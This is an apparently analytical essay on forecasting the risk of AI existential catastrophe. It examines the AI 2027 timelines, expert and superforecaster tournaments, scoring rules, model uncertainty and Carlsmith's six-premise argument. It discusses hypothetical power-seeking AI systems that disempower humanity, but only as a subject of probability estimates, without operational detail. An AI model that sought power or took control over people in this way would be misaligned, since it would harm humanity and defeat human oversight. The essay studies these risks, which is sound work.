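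An infinite task horizon is less absurd than an infinite population. The horizon compares AI with people, so an AI with finite abilities would have an infinite horizon if it did tasks of every length at least as well as people. The forecasters also argued that someone who can carry out a one-year project needs few new skills for a two-year project, which is a reason to expect later doublings to be easier. But neither point supports the figure of 10%. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, the total would be 20*D, or about seven years.

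The forecasters later graded their own predictions and found that progress had reached about 65% of the predicted pace, which they then revised to "more like 75%". They had predicted the superhuman coder 23 months after publication. At 65% of the pace it would take 35 months and arrive around March 2028, and at 75% it would arrive around November 2027. These dates assume that the later steps will be late by the same proportion as the early ones, which is doubtful if AI is supposed to be speeding up its own development by then.

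A grade of 65% or 75% is good for a forecast that many people considered wild. It counts heavily against the prediction that AI would stop improving in 2025, and is a reason to take the forecasters seriously. But the early steps mostly followed from trends that were already visible, so someone who expected steady exponential growth without a final explosion would have predicted much the same for the first year or two. The likelihood ratio between that view and the one in *AI 2027* is therefore close to 1, and if anything the shortfall slightly favours steady growth.

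The later steps in *AI 2027* depend on the research loop becoming strong enough to sustain itself, and the early grades hardly test whether it will. Von Foerster's curve had a better record for 34 years, then failed because people began having fewer children. A better test of *AI 2027* would be whether controlled trials, instead of surveys, show that an extra point on the capabilities index starts to add 15% or more to research productivity. Another would be whether task horizons keep doubling faster once METR has enough long tasks to measure them.

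## Probabilities for an event without precedent

*AI 2027* gave dates for the early steps of its scenario, so its forecasters could grade themselves. Nobody will be able to grade a forecast of human extinction that way. If extinction happens, no one will be left to check the forecast, and if it doesn't, a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance can point out that they gave survival 90%. People still publish probabilities for such catastrophes, from Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6% to the 90% or more given by MIRI's research leaders. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that all such figures are guesses and that governments should not rely on them.

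### Where a probability could come from

Narayanan and Kapoor think we should ask for the evidence behind a probability estimate about AI, just as we would if two strangers announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years. They think a forecaster can offer a sceptic only three kinds of support: past cases, a theory, or her own judgement.

To estimate a driver's risk of an accident, insurers look at the records of drivers of the same age in the same city. Those drivers are the *reference class*, the set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new event is. Choosing the class always takes judgement, and it takes more in politics. In 2015 no country had ever left the euro, so anyone forecasting whether Greece would leave had to decide whether to count failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. For extinction by AI, people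 have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of one.

The choice of reference class can determine the estimate. None of the inventions that people feared would end the world has done so, but many species that had to compete with a much more intelligent one have gone extinct. AI has something in common with both classes, and counting cases can't show which common feature matters.

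Even thousands of past cases may not help in estimating the probability of an unprecedented event. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal uses a list of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which deadlier attacks are steadily rarer. He extends that pattern to an attack that kills everyone and gets a probability of 3 in a billion for the next 50 years, which he advises nobody to take very seriously. The pattern holds over a thousandfold range of deaths, and he had to extend it over a further ten-millionfold range. If attacks in that further range became rarer very slightly faster than the pattern predicts, the probability would be at least a thousand times smaller.

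A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that threatened civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and know how the frequency of impacts falls as size rises. Researchers can use physics and data from nuclear tests to calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. No comparable theory exists for AI. Some forecasters assume that a machine would need about as much computation as a human brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider this much shakier than the asteroid calculation. The assumption also has no bearing on whether people would lose control. titotal points out that the asteroid estimate has a gap too, because nobody can calculate how likely people are to deflect an asteroid they see coming.

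The remaining basis for a probability is the forecaster's judgement. We often trust a forecaster who can't explain her reasoning if she has been right many times before, but those earlier forecasts have to be about similar things. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, her record would not persuade us, because elections are too unlike alien landings. Narayanan and Kapoor think that everyone's record is also too unlike AI to make their forecasts about it persuasive.

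### The guesses inside vague words

People who make these forecasts reply that anyone who refuses to give a number is still guessing. Calling a risk "negligible" is also an estimate, but one reader takes the word to mean one in a thousand and another one in a billion. Narayanan and Kapoor make such estimates themselves. They recommend policies that help "even if the risk is negligible", and they say restricting AI development would probably make extinction more likely. One of their readers asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can forecast the risk.

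Giving probabilities as numbers also makes contradictions easier to notice. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of extinction by AI at one in a million. He also thinks there is a 1% chance that an AI will black out the country next year, and says that if it did, he would raise his estimate to one in a thousand. These figures can't all be right, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already comes to one in 100,000, ten times his total. The contradiction would have been much harder to notice if he had said "tiny", "unlikely" and "more worried".

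People can give numerical probabilities and still misunderstand each other. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their estimate were about a thousand times lower.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) questions the demand for objective probabilities. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large statistical trials either. Anyone who has to decide without such trials must use rough judgements, because doing nothing is also a decision. This is a fair answer to someone who would rather have no estimate than a poor one. But the engineers had examined seals from earlier flights, which is far better evidence than anyone has about superintelligence. Their example therefore doesn't show how far to trust a guess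 about AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that these estimates have very weak support. This is as true of low estimates as of high ones, since a forecaster has no more past cases to support one in a million than to support 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor leave underestimates aside because they think the people who want to restrict AI have to justify their figures, but that is a claim about legitimate policy and doesn't make extinction any less likely.

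### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most thorough attempt to collect such judgements ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, recruited 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and similar subjects. It also recruited 80 *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting events in the short term, usually less than two years ahead. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. The organisers paid bonuses for accuracy and for persuasive written reasons.

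Nobody could pay forecasters in 2100 for correctly predicting extinction, so for long-range questions the tournament's organisers rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say, a method called *reciprocal scoring*. The idea is that careful people who can't coordinate will do best by working out the true answer and expecting others to do the same. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this works when there is hardly any evidence to bring people closer to the truth. They add that participants in later tournaments can start from the first one's published medians.

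These were the estimates for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

| | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the group gave less than | 0.25% | Very close to 0 |
| Median | 3% | 0.38% |
| A quarter of the group gave more than | 12% | 1% |

The medians differ by a factor of eight, and the spread within each group is even larger. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this lack of change would be puzzling if participants had been methodically updating on elusive clues about the future. It would be less puzzling if they had been looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, which is easier when nothing will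 soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that people who were better at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of extinction from every cause. This doesn't show that the worried participants were wrong about AI. Predicting opinions is a different skill from predicting extinction, and someone with an unusual opinion might misjudge what others think even if the opinion is correct.

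The medians also depend on who took part. In the discussion of the institute's announcement, one reader noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. About 42% of the experts had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The AI experts' median of 3% therefore comes from a small and unusual group. The participants stopped updating their forecasts a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

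The wording of the question may matter even more. The institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance of extinction by AI as a percentage, and their median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, it gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete "1 in __". The median was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. titotal thinks this is probably *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. People asked for a percentage think of figures between 1 and 100, while those shown the lightning example think of figures in the millions. The two medians are so far apart that at least one must be wrong by a factor of hundreds.

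One of the institute's employees guessed that wording affects the tournament's participants less, because most of the experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to thinking about probability. That is plausible, but the two groups' estimates differ only eightfold, so even a wording effect many thousands of times weaker than the one among the graduates could exceed that difference.

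### How the near-term questions turned out

The tournament had 172 questions, and by 2025 the answers to 38 of them were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters more so. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened. The first three rows are tests of language models, and the last is the gold-medal standard that AI systems reached in July 2025.

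| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Dividing one column by the other gives likelihood ratios between about 2.2 and 3.7 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. As with Yudkowsky and Soares's six examples of misbehaviour, we can't multiply the ratios, because all four results depend on language models having improved faster than people expected. Counting them as a single surprise would give a ratio of perhaps 3 or 4, which is still a good reason to prefer the experts on this subject.

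Over all 38 questions, however, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. One reason may be that the experts overestimated progress in green technology by more than the superforecasters did. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, the superforecasters expected 320,000, and the actual figure was 10,000. So the experts may have done better on AI because they expected rapid change in whatever field they worked in, and AI did change rapidly. Two questions about climate technology are not enough to show this, but they are a reason not to treat the experts' success with AI as proof of deeper understanding.

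Individually, members of both groups did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all the forecasts did better than the typical individual and slightly better than the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

The correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-range questions and their estimates of the various long-term risks was close to zero. The organisers had hoped that this accuracy would show whose long-range fears to trust, but it didn't. The test was weak, since many of the questions had nothing to do with AI, and the participants who disagreed most about extinction had often agreed about the next few years. Barnett had complained that pessimists could point to no distinctive predictions about the years before doom, and the results suggest that optimists had few either.

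Faster progress should still affect the superforecasters' estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of the risk of extinction by AI when asked to suppose that human-level or transformative AI arrives by 2070. An increase of that size would close much of the gap between the groups, but probably not all of it. The remaining gap presumably reflects disagreement about what such an AI would do, and test scores provide little evidence about that.

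More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030. One question was whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A yes would be nine times as probable on the experts' view as on the superforecasters', but a no would do little to show which group forecast better, since both expected it.

### Whether a track record can expose an exaggerated risk

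Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a long track record can't reveal whether a forecaster tends to exaggerate small risks. They say that if one forecaster puts a risk at 1% and another at one in a million, we could never tell from their past performance which to believe.

They consider two imaginary forecasters, F and G, who predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always knows and reports the true probability. G does too, except that she never goes below 1%, so she reports 1% for an event whose true probability is one in a million. They then grade both with a *scoring rule*, a formula for scoring probability forecasts once the outcome is known. The *logarithmic score* is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the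 event happened and 0 if it didn't.

F is the better forecaster, but her advantage is tiny. They give the same forecast for 99% of events. For an event whose true probability *p* is below 1%, F's average advantage on the logarithmic score is

p ln(p/0.01) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.99)

and averaged over all events this comes to about 0.000025 per forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G, or a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that such exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable".

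But this calculation has F and G predicting different events. Most of the variation in their scores then comes from luck, because one of them may happen to get more events that turn out surprisingly. If they predict the same events, they share that luck. It cancels completely wherever they agree, and only the rare events separate them. The number of forecasts needed for a 95% chance is roughly

N = 1.645² × variance / (average gap)²

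where the variance is that of the difference between their scores on a single event. On different events, each forecaster's score has a variance of about 0.1. On the same events, the difference has a variance of only about 0.000025, by coincidence almost the same number as the average gap. So

N ≈ 2.7 × 0.000025 / 0.000025² ≈ 108,000

The same calculation for the Brier score gives about 80,000 instead of a trillion. These figures are rough because, among 108,000 events, only about five with a true probability below 1% would happen, which is too few for the formula to be very accurate. The real requirement is probably somewhat higher, but still about a thousand times smaller than Narayanan and Kapoor's figure for the logarithmic score. Forecasting tournaments normally give everyone the same questions.

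A tournament could also skip the questions on which F and G agree. If every event had a true probability below 1%, about 1,100 questions would be enough. Very large exaggerations would show up with fewer. Suppose G gives 1% to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million. She would expect three to happen, but almost certainly none will. If her 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be under 5%.

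So a habit of exaggerating small risks is detectable in principle, but detecting it would take hundreds or thousands of questions about unlikely events, and the 2022 tournament has answers to only 38 questions of all kinds. The calculation also doesn't answer their objection about reference classes. Someone who exaggerates the risk of floods and coups may not exaggerate the risk from AI, and nobody can collect 300 independent cases of a species building a superintelligence.

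Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score, while one who overestimates a small risk by one percentage point loses almost nothing. An unsure forecaster therefore has a reason to stay near the top of her range. But suppose she thinks the risk is equally likely to be one in a million or 2%. She gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 1%. That is also the right figure for making decisions, because an even chance of a 2% risk is a 1% risk, so her estimate isn't inflated even though it is far above her lower guess.

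This has little effect on the dispute with MIRI, which is about a forecast of 90% rather than an exaggerated small risk. If MIRI's researchers regularly gave 90% to events that happened 10% of the time, a few dozen forecasting questions would be enough to show it.

### Forecasts made decades ahead

Superforecasters earned their name mostly on questions that resolved within six months, a much shorter range than a forecast for 2100. The obvious way to find out how well people forecast that far ahead is to check old long-range forecasts. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and concluded that it is hard to learn much of value from them.

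Many past forecasts were too vague to grade. One from 1964 was that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet made this true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions. Other forecasts were precise but hard to check. A forecast from 1967 was that about 232 million Americans would be 14 or older in 2000, but the two best sources on the actual number disagree substantially. Few forecasters said how confident they were, so a record of 50% correct could mean good judgement or wild overconfidence. Often there is also no baseline to compare the forecasts with, and a person can build a good record by predicting only the obvious. Even the most famous studies seem to have had no plan for checking their results.

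In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a well-known list of 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000, and wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reports that eight judges later rated about 45% of them as accurate. The best included business computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and the worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Muehlhauser therefore thinks Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident, although the book was ambiguous about how far it was meant as prediction, and no one knows how experts of the time would have done.

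People who have graded individual futurists disagree about whether the record is tolerable or terrible, largely because they include different futurists and read vague sentences more or less generously. The harshest critics say the worst futurists failed because they applied one big idea, such as exponential progress, to subjects they hardly knew, while people with deep knowledge of a field did much better. Defenders of present-day AI forecasts answer that careful models with stated assumptions have little in common with a futurist's book, so the old failures should barely count against these models. This is another dispute about a reference class. Von Foerster's population curve fitted centuries of data and still failed, which suggests that a careful model isn't enough.

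The best long-range evidence comes from Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research gave superforecasters their name. Starting in the 1980s, he asked experts precise questions about events up to 25 years ahead, such as whether a given country would deploy a nuclear or biological weapon. Most of the forecasts in his 2005 book covered five years or less. People often cite the book as evidence that expert forecasts are no better than chance after five years, but Muehlhauser found that accuracy had fallen less than he had assumed. Tetlock and colleagues published further evidence from the long-range questions in 2023. Even excellent accuracy on those questions would not show that experts can forecast an event without precedent, since the questions covered topics such as elections, defence spending and borders, for which there are many past cases.

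The lack of a good record should lower confidence on both sides. Someone who is sure that AI will not cause extinction by 2100 is forecasting more than seventy years ahead, just like someone who is sure that it will.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

A probability usually comes from an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. This possibility is called *model uncertainty*. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for it. If X is the catastrophe, then

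P(X) = P(X if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(X if it is unsound) × P(unsound)

A report that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion gives only the first of these four numbers. Suppose the report looks so solid that we put the chance of a serious flaw at one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if there is a flaw also at one in a thousand. Then the second half of the formula is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, and the total is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

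The chance that an argument is flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They distinguish three kinds of error: the theory may be wrong, the model may leave out something important, or the calculations may contain a mistake, as in 1999, when NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because software used imperial units.

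The main example is the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. No human argument is anywhere near that reliable. If there were even one chance in a trillion that the reasoning had a flaw, the risk would depend almost entirely on how likely disaster would be if it did.

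The formula also lowers very high estimates, as Ord and colleagues note. Suppose an argument concludes that superintelligence will kill everyone with a probability of 99%. Someone thinks the argument has an even chance of being sound, and would put the risk at 5% if it isn't. Her estimate should be

0.99 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.52

She ends up at 52% even though she can find no specific mistake in the argument. The same correction applies to a sceptic whose argument puts the risk at one in a million. The table gives results for both.

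| Chance that the argument is sound | Risk if it is unsound | After an argument for 99% | After an argument for one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 52% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 30% | 64.5% | 15% |
| 90% | 5% | 89.6% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 30% | 92.1% | 3% |

To reach 95% with a fallback of 5%, a pessimist would need to be about 96% sure that the argument is sound. That much confidence seems hard to justify, given how arguments about superintelligence have fared. Turner and colleagues' theorems about power-seeking were correct as mathematics, but Turner himself later decided that optimal policies were a misleading way to approach the subject. In Ord and colleagues' terms, the model was inadequate even though the calculation was right. Likewise, a sceptic who reaches one in a million on the grounds that diminishing returns rule out an intelligence explosion has to allow for the chance that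 they don't, or that AI could defeat people without one.

The result depends heavily on the fallback, the risk we would assume if the argument were unsound. A fallback of 5% isn't neutral, though it can seem modest. titotal imagines asking a friend for the chance that the supervolcano under Yellowstone will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. The friend knows nothing about volcanoes, feels it would be overconfident to be 99% sure of anything, and says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, so in trying to avoid overconfidence he has overestimated the risk by a factor of 700. Ignorance about a specific event is not a reason to think it fairly likely. We can be confident that a particular head of state won't slip on a banana skin and die next year, even if we know very little about the chance of that specific event.

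For AI, the fallback should include evidence that doesn't depend on the argument, such as the behaviour of present models and the speed of progress. People who agree about everything else may disagree about this number, and there is no reference class to settle it. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that allowing for model uncertainty guarantees that a forecast is a guess, since no model can be used to estimate the chance that it is wrong. Ord and colleagues accept that accurate values are unlikely to be available, but think that crude ones are enough to change how we see some estimates. They seem right about figures near 0 or 1, because we can tell without an exact value that the chance of error is far larger than 10⁻⁴⁰, and probably too large to allow 99%.

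A forecaster can recover some confidence by finding a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If two independent arguments for 99% each have an even chance of being sound, the chance that both fail is 25%. If the forecaster still falls back to 5% when both fail, the estimate rises from 52% to about 75%. But this calculation only works if the arguments can fail separately. The comparison with evolution and the power-seeking theorems are both used to argue for catastrophe, and both assume that training will produce an AI that pursues goals of its own. If that assumption is false, both arguments fail, so the second raises the estimate much less than it would if they were independent.

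## Breaking the argument into steps

If one person puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 50%, they may disagree about the whole argument or about a single part of it, and we can't tell which from those two numbers. One way to find out is to divide the argument into steps, ask each person how likely every step is, and multiply the answers. The best-known attempt is Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021).

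### Carlsmith's six premises

The AI systems in Carlsmith's argument can be weaker than a superintelligence. They need to outperform the best humans only at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They also make plans in pursuit of goals and understand reasonably accurately what they would gain from power over people. He defines an *existential catastrophe* as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could happen without extinction.

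Every premise is about what happens by 2070, and every probability assumes that the premises before it are true. The last column gives the median answers of a group of superforecasters who reviewed the argument in 2023. Carlsmith discusses their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

| | Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
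| 1 | People will be able to build such systems, and to afford them. | 65% | 80% |
| 2 | There will be strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 90% |
| 3 | Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use. | 40% | 58% |
| 4 | Some systems will seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 25% |
| 5 | This will grow until nearly all humans have permanently lost power. | 40% | 5% |
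| 6 | That will be an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 40% |
| | All six multiplied together | 5% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith doesn't put much weight on the 5%. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates looked for the premises that had changed but could not find that Carlsmith had published them. Readers can see from the new total that he became more worried, but not which premises worried him more.

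Open Philanthropy also invited about a dozen outside reviewers, including Kokotajlo, Soares and Thorstad. Their totals ran from far below one in a thousand to well over one half. The range is so wide partly because small differences at each step multiply. Someone who gives each of the six premises 60% ends up with a total of 5%. With 80% for each, the total is 26%, and with 90% it is 53%. All three people might call every step "likely", but the first and last totals differ by more than a factor of ten.

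The table shows that Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree most about the last three premises. The superforecasters were more worried than he was about the first three, where their probabilities multiply to 42% and his to 21%. On the last three, theirs multiply to 0.5% and his to 25%. The largest gap on a single premise is eightfold, at premise 5, which is close to premise 3 of the standard argument, that AI systems will get their way against human opposition.

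The gap at premise 6 is of a different kind. Carlsmith thinks that whether a future without human control would be a catastrophe is largely a philosophical question, so he sees less reason to defer to people chosen for their skill at predicting events. That seems right, since no later event could show who had answered the question correctly. Overall, he moved his estimates only somewhat towards the superforecasters', because their written reasons mostly didn't persuade him. But he accepts that he should move a little, since their agreement would have made him more confident.

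### Why each number assumes the earlier steps

For any three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B)

This formula is always true as written. If we use the plain probabilities of B and C instead, it is true only if the events are independent.

Suppose it is either hard or easy to give an AI good goals, with an even chance of each. If it's hard, each of three steps towards disaster has a 90% chance of happening, and if it's easy, each has a 10% chance. Considered alone, every step has a 50% chance, and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 is 12.5%. But if the first step happens, good goals are probably hard to instil, so the second step now has a probability of 82%. If that happens too, the third has a probability of 89%. The right answer is

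0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 ≈ 36.5%

which is about three times the naive one. Carlsmith warns that people find it hard to imagine properly that the earlier premises have come true, and so tend to treat the premises as less connected than they are.

### Nate Silver and the multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks people do this so badly that they should give up the method. He calls the mistake the *multiple-stage fallacy*. The main example in *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to become the Republican candidate for president. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, which comes to about 2% when multiplied together. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but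 prediction markets gave Trump 75%, and he won the nomination.

Arbital grants that a low estimate may have been reasonable in 2015. The clearer mistake was in the later stages. Silver was probably picturing the Trump of 2015, who looked like a weak candidate, trying to collect delegates the following spring, but a Trump who had already won the early contests would be much stronger. The final stage also turned out to be unnecessary, because Trump collected enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention. People are also reluctant to give a step a probability as high as 95%, so a long enough list makes almost anything look improbable. A sceptic who wants a low number can keep adding steps, and ten steps at 70% each multiply to less than 3%.

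Carlsmith knew of this objection and tried to test for it by rewriting his argument with three premises. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. This is only slightly reassuring, because he had tried to keep the two sets of numbers consistent.

The superforecasters' answers look like better evidence of the fallacy. Their overall estimate was 1%, five times the product of their medians. But a gap like that can arise even if nobody has made a mistake. Take three forecasters and two steps. The first forecaster gives the steps 100% and 20%, the second gives them 20% and 100%, and the third gives 20% to both. The median for each step is 20%, and those medians multiply to 4%. Yet two of the three have a total of 20%, so that is the median total. To find out whether dividing the argument lowered anyone's estimate, we have to compare each person's own product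 with the same person's direct estimate. (Good Judgment, the company that ran the exercise, did ask the superforecasters whether theirs differed.)

Yudkowsky calls the approach "a doomed methodology". Another of his examples was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of how likely cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them, was to work. Kaufman replies in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that he wasn't looking for a low answer, since he wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand what probability would make him sign up. He thinks that listing the steps forces people to think them through. Carlsmith adds that an argument with very few premises can hide how many things have to happen, in the same way that vivid stories mislead people in the conjunction fallacy.

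Kaufman and Carlsmith have the stronger argument. One election is little evidence against a method, and people can look for the kinds of errors in Silver's estimate. If six things really do have to happen, omitting five of them from the estimate doesn't make the outcome more likely.

### Chains of survival and lists of routes

Eli Lifland, one of the invited reviewers, argues in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that Carlsmith's framing may lower everyone's estimates of the risk. Carlsmith asks how the world could reach a catastrophe, but Lifland would rather ask how it could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. That may also take many steps. If it takes six, each with a 90% chance of going right, we have only a 53% chance of getting there.

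So the same arithmetic can make either catastrophe or survival look improbable, depending on which one somebody breaks into a chain of steps. *A model-based approach to AI existential risk* reports a discussion in which participants thought Carlsmith's structure was biased towards optimism. They recommended balancing optimism and pessimism rather than replacing his structure with one biased towards pessimism.

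A pessimist can make Silver's mistake in reverse. According to *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, anyone who lists enough routes to an outcome, and slightly overestimates each, can make it look very likely. Ten mutually exclusive routes at 5% each add up to 50%, but if the true figure for each is 2%, the total is 20%. People rarely do this sum openly. They tend to call the case for disaster "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several routes would be enough, and leave the listener to imagine a large total.

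Treating the routes as independent also makes disaster look too likely. In the example with hard and easy goals, suppose the three events are now separate routes to disaster, any one of which is enough. Assuming independence, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. But if good goals are easy to instil, all three routes will probably fail together, so the real figure is 63.5%. When the events formed a chain, the same assumption made the chain look too unlikely.

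### Bates and the misleading average

Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk to put probabilities on a version of Carlsmith's steps that assumes somebody builds human-level AI. Fourteen of them considered themselves at least marginally expert. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI. When asked for the total directly, respondents gave 23.2% on average, so dividing the argument into steps seems to have lowered their estimates only a little.

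Bates then had a computer pick one person's answer at random for each step and multiply the answers, 5,000 times over. The risk was below 3% in about half of these simulations and at least 50% in about 5% of them. A low answer affects the result more than a high one. Four steps at 60% followed by one at 10% leave a risk of about 1%, and even a next step at 100% can't raise it. Bates's headline figure of 1.6% is the *geometric mean* of the simulations, found by multiplying the 5,000 results together and taking the 5,000th root.

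Bates is right that an average can hide a very uneven spread and match none of the actual cases. People would act very differently if they knew the risk was tiny than if they knew it was enormous, so Bates wants more research into which it is.

It doesn't follow that the chance of catastrophe is 1.6%. Suppose there is an even chance that the risk is 40% and an even chance that it is 0.1%. The geometric mean is 2%, but if a hundred planets took this gamble, about twenty would suffer a catastrophe. The ordinary average, 20%, is the right figure for a bet or an insurance premium. The geometric mean is also extremely sensitive to the smallest numbers. A single answer of zero could make it zero, and Bates's rule was to count such answers as 1%.

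He acknowledges another weakness in his method. It combines one person's answer about alignment with another person's answer about containment, as though the two were unrelated. If whatever makes one step likely also makes the others likely, low answers should be combined with other low answers and high with high, and mixing them at random gives the wrong spread.

The main dispute in the survey was over the same step that the superforecasters identified, which is whether a misbehaving AI would go on to disempower nearly everyone. The experts averaged 76% on this step and the whole group averaged 57%, though the two gave similar answers at most steps. Bates says this step accounts for almost all of the difference between their totals.

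### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

Surveys record disagreements, but in an *adversarial collaboration* opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* summarises one from April and May 2023, and its *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) is the full report. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked with eleven experts who were worried about AI. The worried experts were referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

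Over eight weeks they read, wrote forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this work and the typical worried participant 31. Their main task was to look for *cruxes*, questions due to be settled by 2030 whose answers would change their minds about catastrophe by 2100. The table gives each group's median answers.

| | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
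| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being because of AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

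The two groups hardly moved towards each other, and many participants said something other than the arguments had changed their estimates. But both groups expected very capable AI this century, and they didn't disagree much about whether it would eventually do terrible harm. They disagreed about how soon after its arrival AI would run the world. The sceptics expected a gap of centuries, partly because some of them thought AI would also need strong physical abilities and a long tail of tasks would still require people.

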